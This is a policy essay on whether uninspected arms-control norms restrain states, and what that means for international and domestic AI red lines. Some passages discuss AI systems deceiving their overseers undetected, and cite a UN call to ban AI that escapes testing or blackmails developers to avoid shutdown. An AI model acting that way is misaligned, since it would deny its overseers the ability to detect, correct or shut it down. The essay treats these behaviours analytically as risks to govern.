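Governments have made dozens of arms control agreements without inspection rights, and some of the conduct they prohibited has since become rare. This record can show whether social penalties and shared expectations restrain real governments and not only the players in a model. But it is hard to interpret, because a state that holds back may be respecting a rule, fearing retaliation or not wanting the weapon. The cases of poison gas, nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and cyberattacks all raise this problem, but together they suggest that uninspected rules work best when a breach is easy to see and states have other reasons to hold back.

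### How norms are supposed to work

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, and breaking it brings criticism or other social penalties even where no one can enforce it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm's life cycle in three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. Many norms never get further, but if enough governments join, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly as early adopters press the others to follow. Finally, people internalize the norm, taking it for granted and no longer considering the alternative.

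Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of the world's states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach its first twenty states, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. It also matters which states join, because a norm can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. For a red line on frontier AI, these are the few whose companies build the most capable systems, so a hundred signatures from other countries would not make up for the absence of the United States or China.

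Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a government may follow a norm it would rather ignore because it wants to look legitimate to its own citizens, belong among its peers, or be well thought of. A state with a reputation for breaking rules also loses trust that it needs in other dealings. Internalized norms don't require an audience. Professional training can teach people to value certain things above others, as medical training does with life, and those people then carry the norm into the agencies that employ them.

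The arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes in *Stigmatizing Nuclear Threats*, "Without norms there would be no norm breakers." If no rule exists, bad conduct may become normal because critics have no agreed standard to cite against it. Krepon wants governments to condemn every nuclear threat until only outliers make them. He admits that leaders will keep making threats as long as they find them useful. On this view, a norm gives other governments grounds to penalize violators, but they still have to decide to do so.

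Finnemore and Sikkink warn against inferring a norm from good behavior, since the norm is supposed to explain the behavior. They look for governments that feel obliged to justify themselves. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognized a norm against them. Such a justification is good evidence that a norm exists, but it doesn't show that the norm changed what anyone did. Showing that requires a case in which a government wanted to break the rule, was able to, and had no other good reason to hold back.

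Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms tend to be more effective, and that campaigns spread well across cultures when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and the chain from cause to effect is short. By that standard, the AI red lines on weapons and deception are both at a disadvantage. The harm from a weapon is horrifying, but the causal chain is long, running from a model's answer through a laboratory to the victims, while deceiving an overseer may injure nobody at the time.

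### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of gas and germ weapons in war. It does not forbid making or storing them, and it has no inspectors. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it, so for them the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

The European powers kept that promise on the battlefields of the Second World War, although they held large stocks of gas. But Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, when both countries belonged to the Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and in the 1980s Iraq used it against Iran and against Iraq's own Kurdish population.

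The victims in these cases had little or no gas to retaliate with. This fits Schelling's view that the Protocol set the terms of restraint and states kept to them because they feared retaliation. If stigma had been enough, it should have protected Ethiopia as well as Britain. Commanders also had practical reasons to avoid gas, which drifts with the wind and does less harm to troops wearing masks.

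Retaliation doesn't explain everything, however. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist Richard Price, who argues that gas was prohibited even though it is no more terrible than other weapons that weren't. He thinks its association with poison, which was already taboo, helped the prohibition survive. So norms may explain why gas was singled out, even if fear of retaliation did much to stop armies from using it.

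Exposure did not reliably bring punishment either. During the Iran-Iraq war, United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks on Iran, and the Security Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions. The reaction was much stronger after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the established norms on chemical and biological weapons were essential to coordinating the sanctions on Iraq and an invasive inspection program. But the sanctions had begun as a response to the invasion of Kuwait, so the norms probably did more to determine what Iraq had to give up than to prompt the sanctions.

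An inspected ban followed with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It prohibits developing, producing and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and an international organization inspects its members. By 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The Protocol's defenders can point out that negotiators did not have to begin by arguing over whether gas was a legitimate weapon. But inspection arrived some seventy years after the original rule, once the Cold War had ended and Iraq's gas attacks had shown how little that rule protected the weak. Inspection did not end the use of gas either, since Syria carried out gas attacks after joining the Convention in 2013.

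### Nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers have never accepted a general legal ban on using them. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them.

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) attributes part of the change to a taboo on using nuclear weapons first. She defines the taboo as a belief that first use is wrong, as distinct from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945. She argues that a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons pushed for the taboo, while the United States resisted it for years because it wanted to be free to rely on nuclear weapons. The taboo was therefore not simply a rule that powerful states made for themselves.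 Related treaties then added forums where a government would have to defend a nuclear strike.

Deterrence, the obvious rival explanation, doesn't account for restraint in the early years, when the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald notes that the superpowers reached a stalemate only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form. In her account of the Korean War, as summarized in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), many of President Eisenhower's advisers thought atomic weapons could stop China's counteroffensive, but worries about public reaction at home and abroad held him back.

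A skeptic can explain even Korea without a taboo. The victim might have a nuclear-armed patron, the bomb might be of little military use against the available targets, or the attacker might fear setting a precedent. That fear is self-interested, but it depends on a shared line, because a nuclear attack sets a dangerous precedent only if other governments see a nuclear bomb as different in kind from a large conventional one. Tannenwald points out that people had to create this distinction and then defend it. Smaller and more accurate nuclear weapons now make it harder to defend. In an interview about their paper, *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), Larkin and Goddard describe how someone could set two norms against each other by arguing that a small, precise nuclear strike would kill fewer people than a conventional war.

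### What the public would accept

If the nuclear taboo were absolute, people's opposition to nuclear use should not depend much on what a strike would achieve. *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (Washington Monthly, 2011) describes this test in discussing a working paper later published as *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013). The researchers asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda and varied how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. Support for the nuclear option rose dramatically when it had a military advantage. Most opponents seemed to worry that other states might follow the example and attack the United States or its allies.

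Ordinary polls had suggested a firmer aversion to using nuclear weapons. In 1945, according to the security website War on the Rocks, 53.5 percent of Americans supported dropping both atomic bombs on Japan, and another 22.7 percent wished Truman had used many more before Japan could surrender. By 2015, those figures had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 percent. But judging a past decision is different from facing Truman's choice, with American soldiers' lives at stake.

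Sagan and Valentino recreated that choice in July 2015 for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. They wrote a news story in which Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either march on Tehran or use a nuclear weapon (Stanford News, 2017). The sample was 620 Americans (Truthout, *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*). Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60 percent supported killing 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers, and that almost as many approved when the civilian toll was two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

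A larger experiment found less support for nuclear strikes but a similar willingness to trade foreign civilians' lives for those of American soldiers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on 2,957 American adults, surveyed online in September and October 2024, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. They had to choose between continuing a ground war that America would win anyway and launching a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8 percent when the scenario gave no figure for American losses, and 50 percent when continuing the war would kill 40,000 Americans. For a strike that would kill two million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

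Support for a nuclear strike also depended on the options people were given. Among people whose only nuclear option was the strike killing two million, 27.6 percent chose it. When the researchers added the smaller strike, total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent. Many people who had rejected the larger attack accepted the smaller one, and some called it a bargain or a lesser evil.

About 70 percent of all the choices were still for the ground war, so the aversion is real, though it isn't the unthinking refusal that the word "taboo" suggests. The 2024 totals may be lower partly because the surveys asked different questions. Sagan's figures count people who approved of a strike, while the later survey made people choose between a strike and continuing the war.

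Other experiments suggest that norms have more influence. Goddard and Larkin report that Carpenter and Montgomery reran one of the earlier experiments with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrained opinion. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino later found that attitudes shift with the arguments people encounter in the press. The respondents in these experiments do not control nuclear weapons. In research on Cold War wargames, also cited by Goddard and Larkin, elites worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. The surveys still count against one part of the theory, because leaders who hold back for fear of public disgust may be overestimating it.

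### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2007, after negotiations in a United Nations forum stalled, a group of governments began their own talks in Oslo. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues credit the talks' success to an agreed goal, a two-year deadline, voting in place of vetoes, and including campaign groups. The resulting convention bans the use, production, storage and transfer of cluster munitions. Its members report on their own progress, but nobody has a standing right to inspect them.

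The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 111 member states, according to Tefera and colleagues. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Tefera and colleagues say the norm against these weapons has nevertheless damaged the reputations of states that use them, but they don't measure the damage. The reaction to the United States sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 is some evidence that the norm exists. President Biden felt obliged to defend the decision as a difficult one, and several allies restated their opposition, though the shipments went ahead.

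Britain, France and Germany destroyed sizable stocks under the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It is less clear whether they gave up much, because they faced no imminent invasion at the time, belonged to a nuclear-armed alliance and had other munitions. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, is a harder test. In 2025 it became the first country to leave the convention, saying it might need the weapons to defend itself. Its withdrawal suggests that at least one member's commitment depended on feeling safe, though it doesn't prove that others would leave under pressure.

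### Cyberattacks

The closest precedent in software is a set of eleven voluntary norms that government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on at the United Nations in 2015. Under one norm, a state should not knowingly conduct or support cyber activity that violates international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. The reference to international law leaves room for argument, since governments disagree about how it applies to computer networks. The norms have no inspectors, and it's hard to imagine what an inspector would look for, because the same secret access to a power company's computers can be used for spying, which the norms do not forbid, or for sabotage.

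In December 2015 the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the experts' report. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. Eight months later the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Russia denied responsibility.

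Defenders of the norms can reply that the worst attacks people feared have not happened and that governments endorsed the same norms again in 2021. But states may have other reasons for restraint. They may fear retaliation, or prefer to use their access to foreign networks for spying, which sabotage would end. The norms did give accusers an agreed text to cite, which is roughly what Krepon's argument predicts. But the clearest evidence about conduct is that somebody kept attacking the kind of target the text was meant to protect. Of the four cases, this one offers the least evidence of restraint and is the most like AI.

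### Why counting treaties doesn't settle the question

States often agree to rules that nobody will check. Tefera and colleagues used an Uppsala University database to examine 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, and sorted them into those with independent verification, self-reporting, consultation, or no oversight. The largest group, nearly 40 percent, had no oversight. States made 17 independently verified agreements in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, a later verified treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

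*Trust but Quantify*, by a second Uppsala team (Miars, Riley and colleagues), scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification provisions are. The score combines features such as the number of mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, and whether inspections happen automatically.

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms) | 58.69 |
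| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions. Miars and colleagues think political conditions explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The Americans and Soviets could demand a lot of inspection from each other because both had the motive and the means, while agreements among many states tended to have weaker checks.

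Small differences in the scores probably mean little. For example, the Antarctic Treaty lets its principal members inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores slightly lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspectors. More importantly, neither analysis measures whether the agreements changed anyone's behavior. The existence of about 50 agreements without oversight might be evidence that states can restrain themselves on trust, or that they will sign almost any agreement that doesn't require them to give anything up.

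Even a perfect record of compliance wouldn't settle whether prohibitions without inspection restrain states, because states tend to choose agreements they expect to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars who had found that states usually keep their agreements with little enforcement, and who had concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She hears about as few wrong notes there as in a rival district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

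A ban's compliance rate doesn't show whether the ban changed any state's behavior. Suppose that 80 of 100 states don't want a certain weapon. If only those 80 sign a ban and all of them comply, the compliance rate is 100 percent, but the ban has changed nothing. If five of the other 20 also sign and give up the weapon because of the ban, the rate is still 100 percent.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. An agreement to cut them by 5 percent holds if a cheat faces two periods of punishment, but even endless punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Deeper agreements therefore need larger penalties. Many arms agreements have been shallow. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear treaty, would have let the two superpowers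 increase their total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, which they were already planning to do.

The objection has limits. Downs and colleagues accept that some later treaties made large cuts, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet Union had already changed what Moscow wanted. They don't object to shallow agreements in themselves, and their argument applies mainly to prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, a rule can be useful without much enforcement. The historical record is therefore modestly encouraging for red lines that governments would mostly like to keep, but it offers much less evidence about red lines that a government in a race might badly want to break, such as a ban on self-improving systems.

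### Breaches that nobody sees

A gas attack leaves casualties, monitoring stations can detect a nuclear explosion, and cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that people find in their fields. A cyberattack on a power grid cuts off electricity, though it may take months to establish who was responsible. In all four cases, someone outside the offending government usually learns that something has happened, so other states have at least a chance to object.

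Violations of the naval treaties between the world wars were harder to detect. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships, which are hard to hide but hard to weigh from a distance. Downs and colleagues cite historical research showing that Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced and that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Two American aircraft carriers also exceeded the limit. Even when American officials knew or suspected that Japan was cheating, domestic politics discouraged them from responding.

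Successful deception by an AI system would be harder to see than a cruiser built over a treaty's size limit, even for the people who work most closely with the system. If an AI system helped someone make a weapon, the result may be visible, such as an outbreak of disease, without revealing that the system contributed. The only evidence might be one conversation in a company's records. If the user ran a downloaded model on a private computer, there might be no record at all.

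A state suffers no reputational penalty for a violation that nobody discovers. An internalized norm might still prevent one, because scientists and engineers who think a certain kind of system is wrong may refuse to build it even in secret. This safeguard is not dependable, since the Soviet Union found plenty of scientists for its secret germ weapons program after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. A norm also influences only people, so it has no direct effect on an AI system that deceives its makers against their wishes, although it can lead the makers to search harder for deception.

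But stigma may also discourage developers from looking for deception in their systems. A developer that tests its systems thoroughly and publishes the results will report more deception than one that barely looks. If other governments and the public penalize every reported breach, the more careful developer will be penalized more. A norm against deceptive systems would avoid this problem only if people mostly criticized developers that failed to look, or that found deception and kept the system running.

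## What have governments already agreed about AI without verification?

The closest things to international red lines on AI so far are a few sentences that American and Chinese leaders have endorsed at summits. None is a treaty or provides a way to check compliance. They restrict what people do with AI rather than how AI systems behave, and the most recent one is known publicly only from the American government's account.

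### The Lima affirmation

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes this phrase and notes that it was not a formal agreement. The two presidents also affirmed that their countries should develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly, according to the chronology in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). These statements come from read-outs, the accounts that governments publish after a meeting, which create no legal obligation.

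The affirmation came with no means of checking it, and one would be hard to devise, because whether a launch needs a person's approval depends on procedures and software in the most secret part of a country's armed forces. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. If a president received a false warning from an AI system that missiles were ten minutes away, the decision would still be a human's, but perhaps with little real choice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on red lines within those systems instead, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

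The United States gave up nothing at Lima, because it had already joined Britain and France in 2022 in publicly promising to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the Biden administration had also forbidden the use of AI to get around its launch procedures a month before Lima. The new development was China's public declaration, which it had resisted making until then. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether China also changed any plans.

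### The US–China dialogue

The Lima affirmation followed a single round of official talks. After Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in 2023, their governments agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the first session was in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call that session a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. Even so, aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear affirmation. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

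MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point came in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in Beijing the next month. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments published nearly identical passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. They announced a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither passage prohibits anything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both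 sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text still called it AI.

Bessent set modest aims for the dialogue in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the next round as upcoming. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any result from it.

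### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), AsiaOne's version of a Reuters report, quotes him describing the understanding in at least three different ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

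These are different rules. The first would cover a single drone choosing a single target. The third would cover only the start of a large operation, so an AI system could run the operation once a person had approved it. The White House does not appear to have published a text showing which version the presidents meant.

The Chinese account contains none of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), posted on the Chinese government's website, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own position and does not mention military AI. It does report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it does not leave out agreements as a rule.

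| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both leaders affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both sides agree to a dialogue and an incident channel for "SI" | The same, for "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both leaders agree that humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |

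Xi may still have agreed to what Bessent described. The Chinese government may regard the exchange as private, or it may think that "human control" already covers military decisions. But a declaration changes expectations best when it is common knowledge, and this understanding is not. A Chinese officer who reads only the official account won't learn that China has accepted a limit on military AI. If the United States later accused China of violating that limit, it would have no Chinese text to cite. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima affirmation but is weaker in this respect.

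The understanding would also be easy to comply with. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work, and "involved" is a low standard. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked at the report again and discovered that a chatbot had helped write it. Because humans were involved throughout, boarding the ship would not have broken any of Bessent's three versions.

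Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and he seems to be right. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". A government can do both and still require someone to approve each major operation. This makes the rule easier to keep but also suggests that it restricts very little.

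### No behavioral line so far

The Lima and Shenzhen statements set red lines on how people use AI, not on how AI systems behave, so an AI system that deceived its operators or helped someone design a pathogen would not violate either statement.

No government appears to have promised another that its AI systems will not deceive their overseers or help people build weapons. Governments probably came closest at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the European Union recognized that severe risks could come from models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight, including by deception. They planned to work on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, but did not ban systems that cross those thresholds. China did not sign.

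Xi's phrase about human control is closer to a behavioral line than anything Bessent described, because it concerns the AI itself and isn't confined to war, but it is too vague to serve as one. A system might count as "under human control" because someone can switch it off, it follows instructions, or its maker holds a government license. A system that deceives its overseers could still have an off switch and a licensed maker, and it might seem to follow instructions.

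The US–China dialogue might lead to something more specific. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes that the two countries share methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or intentionally evade a human operator's control. These abilities are close to those covered by the Beijing scientists' red lines on weapons and deception. But sharing tests would not commit either government to act on the results.

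### Should the two governments seek more?

American analysts disagreed about this in the months before the Shenzhen meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against aiming for a treaty "or even shared norms". They want officials with technical expertise to meet regularly and exchange methods for assessing and reducing a short list of risks, with neither side making concessions. They accept that the two governments might eventually discuss red lines, after rebuilding a minimum of trust.

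Their reading of the Lima affirmation supports this advice. They argue that each government wanted to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce the policy. This makes Lima a clear example of what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement. Earlier American policies fit this reading well. China's months of resistance fit it less well, since a government that was only restating its own policy had little reason to hold out. But China may have objected to the setting because it was reluctant to discuss nuclear arms with the United States at all.

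But in an assurance game, a parallel declaration can help even if each side already prefers to keep the rule, because it may reduce each side's doubt that the other will keep it. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves suggest that Lima might be a model for later understandings. If enough such statements accumulated and governments began to criticize departures from them, a shared norm would form, whether or not anyone intended it.

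Sheehan also wants the two countries to move in parallel, and he regards binding agreements as a bonus. He doesn't think trust is necessary. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, their American counterparts can't simply believe them. But a detailed discussion often reveals whether the other side has put serious thought and effort into the problem. This is better evidence than a promise, because officials who have never run a test will struggle to discuss its difficulties. Sheehan acknowledges that a convincing discussion doesn't guarantee action. A government may understand a danger well and still accept it for the sake of a lead.

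MacCarthy and Schonander also describe two positions that are more ambitious. The industry analyst Paul Triolo agrees that the dialogue won't be about arms control, but he thinks it could set up a crisis mechanism in which the two governments "define red lines" on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. Most of these red lines would restrict how AI is used, although one on biosecurity might come close to a ban on AI assistance with weapons. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

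Triolo's proposal looks more achievable without verification than McGuire's. A government can help define a red line in advance without giving up any capability, and in a crisis both sides would know what they were arguing about. McGuire's constraints would do more if governments kept them. However, they would restrict development itself, and a government that cheated secretly could gain a lasting advantage, so each government would have good reason to demand verification first.

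Several Chinese experts hold views closer to Triolo's. Sun would extend the Lima affirmation to Britain, France and Russia and bring it into the United Nations. This would be a small step for Britain and France after their promise in 2022, so the main change would be adding Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also lists nuclear command as a subject for red lines. But she warns that China would not accept being drawn into "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US", so American-designed inspections would be difficult.

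### Proposals from the United Nations and Britain

Proposals outside the US–China talks are broader, and some concern the behavior of AI systems. On September 7, 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. He described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A ban on either would be a behavioral red line, but Türk can't impose one on governments.

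In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks to be created within a year. He thinks international oversight is needed to keep humans in control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Oversight implies some outside check, but that could mean anything from annual reports to inspections.

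Britain has been more specific. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
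- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is a line on AI behavior, stated as a requirement rather than a prohibition. People must be able to tell when a system is going wrong, so the system must not successfully hide it from them, which is close to the Beijing line on deception. The third guardrail explicitly requires independent checks, but experts who inspected commercial laboratories would not find a government's secret program. The G20's declarations are not legally binding either, and the group works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. Euronews summed up the two presidents' positions in its headline on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls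 for safety cooperation* (2026).

### What has changed, and the 2026 deadline

No public evidence shows that any of these statements has led a government to cancel a system, change a procedure or delay a release. So far they have affected what governments say and whom they talk to. China has publicly accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons, China and the United States have agreed to discuss AI again, and diplomats could ask other states to adopt the sentence agreed in Lima. Nobody has yet had to justify a breach of the Lima affirmation, so it hasn't been put to Finnemore and Sikkink's test for a norm.

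Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline of the end of 2026 for clear and verifiable red lines. The Lima affirmation is fairly clear but unverifiable, and the Shenzhen understanding is neither clear nor verifiable. One more summit remains this year, the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before then, but only for discussion. Guterres's timetable runs to late 2027, and Britain hopes to conclude its compact that year, so even supporters of an agreement are now planning for a later date.

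## Can a red line be turned into domestic law that courts can enforce?

A government can search data centers on its own soil even when it can't inspect a rival's. Its regulators can demand documents, its courts can make executives testify under oath, its prosecutors can threaten people with prison, and its laws can protect employees who report a crime. Each state may therefore be able to enforce a red line at home even if it can't verify that other states comply, and an international agreement could give legislatures a text to copy. Governments have already tried writing an international ban into domestic law with biological weapons.

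### The biological weapons precedent

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. Each state chooses its own measures. Britain passed a Biological Weapons Act in 1974. The United States ratified the convention in 1975 but did not create a specific crime until 1990, when the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 became law. Under the act, anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organization to do so, can go to prison for life.

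Many other states were slow too. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council ordered every country to ban terrorists and other private groups from making such weapons. More than a hundred of the convention's nearly 190 members now have laws against making biological weapons, but many of these laws have gaps, for example in how laboratories must secure dangerous germs.

The American law has sent people to prison. The first people convicted, in 1995, were two members of an anti-government group in Minnesota who had made the poison ricin. The wife of one of them had handed it to a sheriff. In 2023 a court sentenced Pascale Ferrier to almost 22 years for mailing ricin to President Trump and to officials in Texas. In Germany, a court gave a man ten years in 2020 for making ricin for a planned attack. These prosecutions relied on relatives, intercepted letters and police searches, which a treaty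 inspector could not have used. But the defendants were all private individuals with small amounts of poison, not people working for a government weapons program.

The American law also originally allowed people to possess biological agents unless prosecutors could show that the owner wanted a weapon. When Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995, prosecutors therefore charged him with fraud over the way he had placed the order. In 2001 Congress made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so prosecutors could win without proving what the owner intended. Legislators drafting an AI red line would also have to decide whether to punish bad intentions or conduct that has no good explanation.

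Existing weapons law might cover part of the AI red line on weapons. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025. Several participants wanted courts to apply the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties to AI, because negotiating new treaties might produce weaker rules. Existing law would work better against users than against developers. Under the American biological weapons statute, a court could convict someone who used a chatbot to design a pathogen as a weapon, but probably not a company that was unaware of the conversation, because it would not have "knowingly" helped.

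### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a red-line law for AI. Article 5, which took effect in February 2025, originally banned eight practices:

- using manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in a similar way
- scoring people's social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
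- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions

Most of these red lines restrict how people use AI. The ban on deceptive techniques protects people from harmful manipulation, but it was not written to protect an engineer from a system that hides what it has done.

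A newer ban is closer to a behavioral line. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that since December 2, 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system that generates realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generates child sexual abuse material. The ban describes what the system does and makes people responsible for offering or using it. This is a sensible way to turn a behavioral line into law. A regulator can also investigate a suspect product by looking at its output, though a similar check would rarely be enough to reveal deception.

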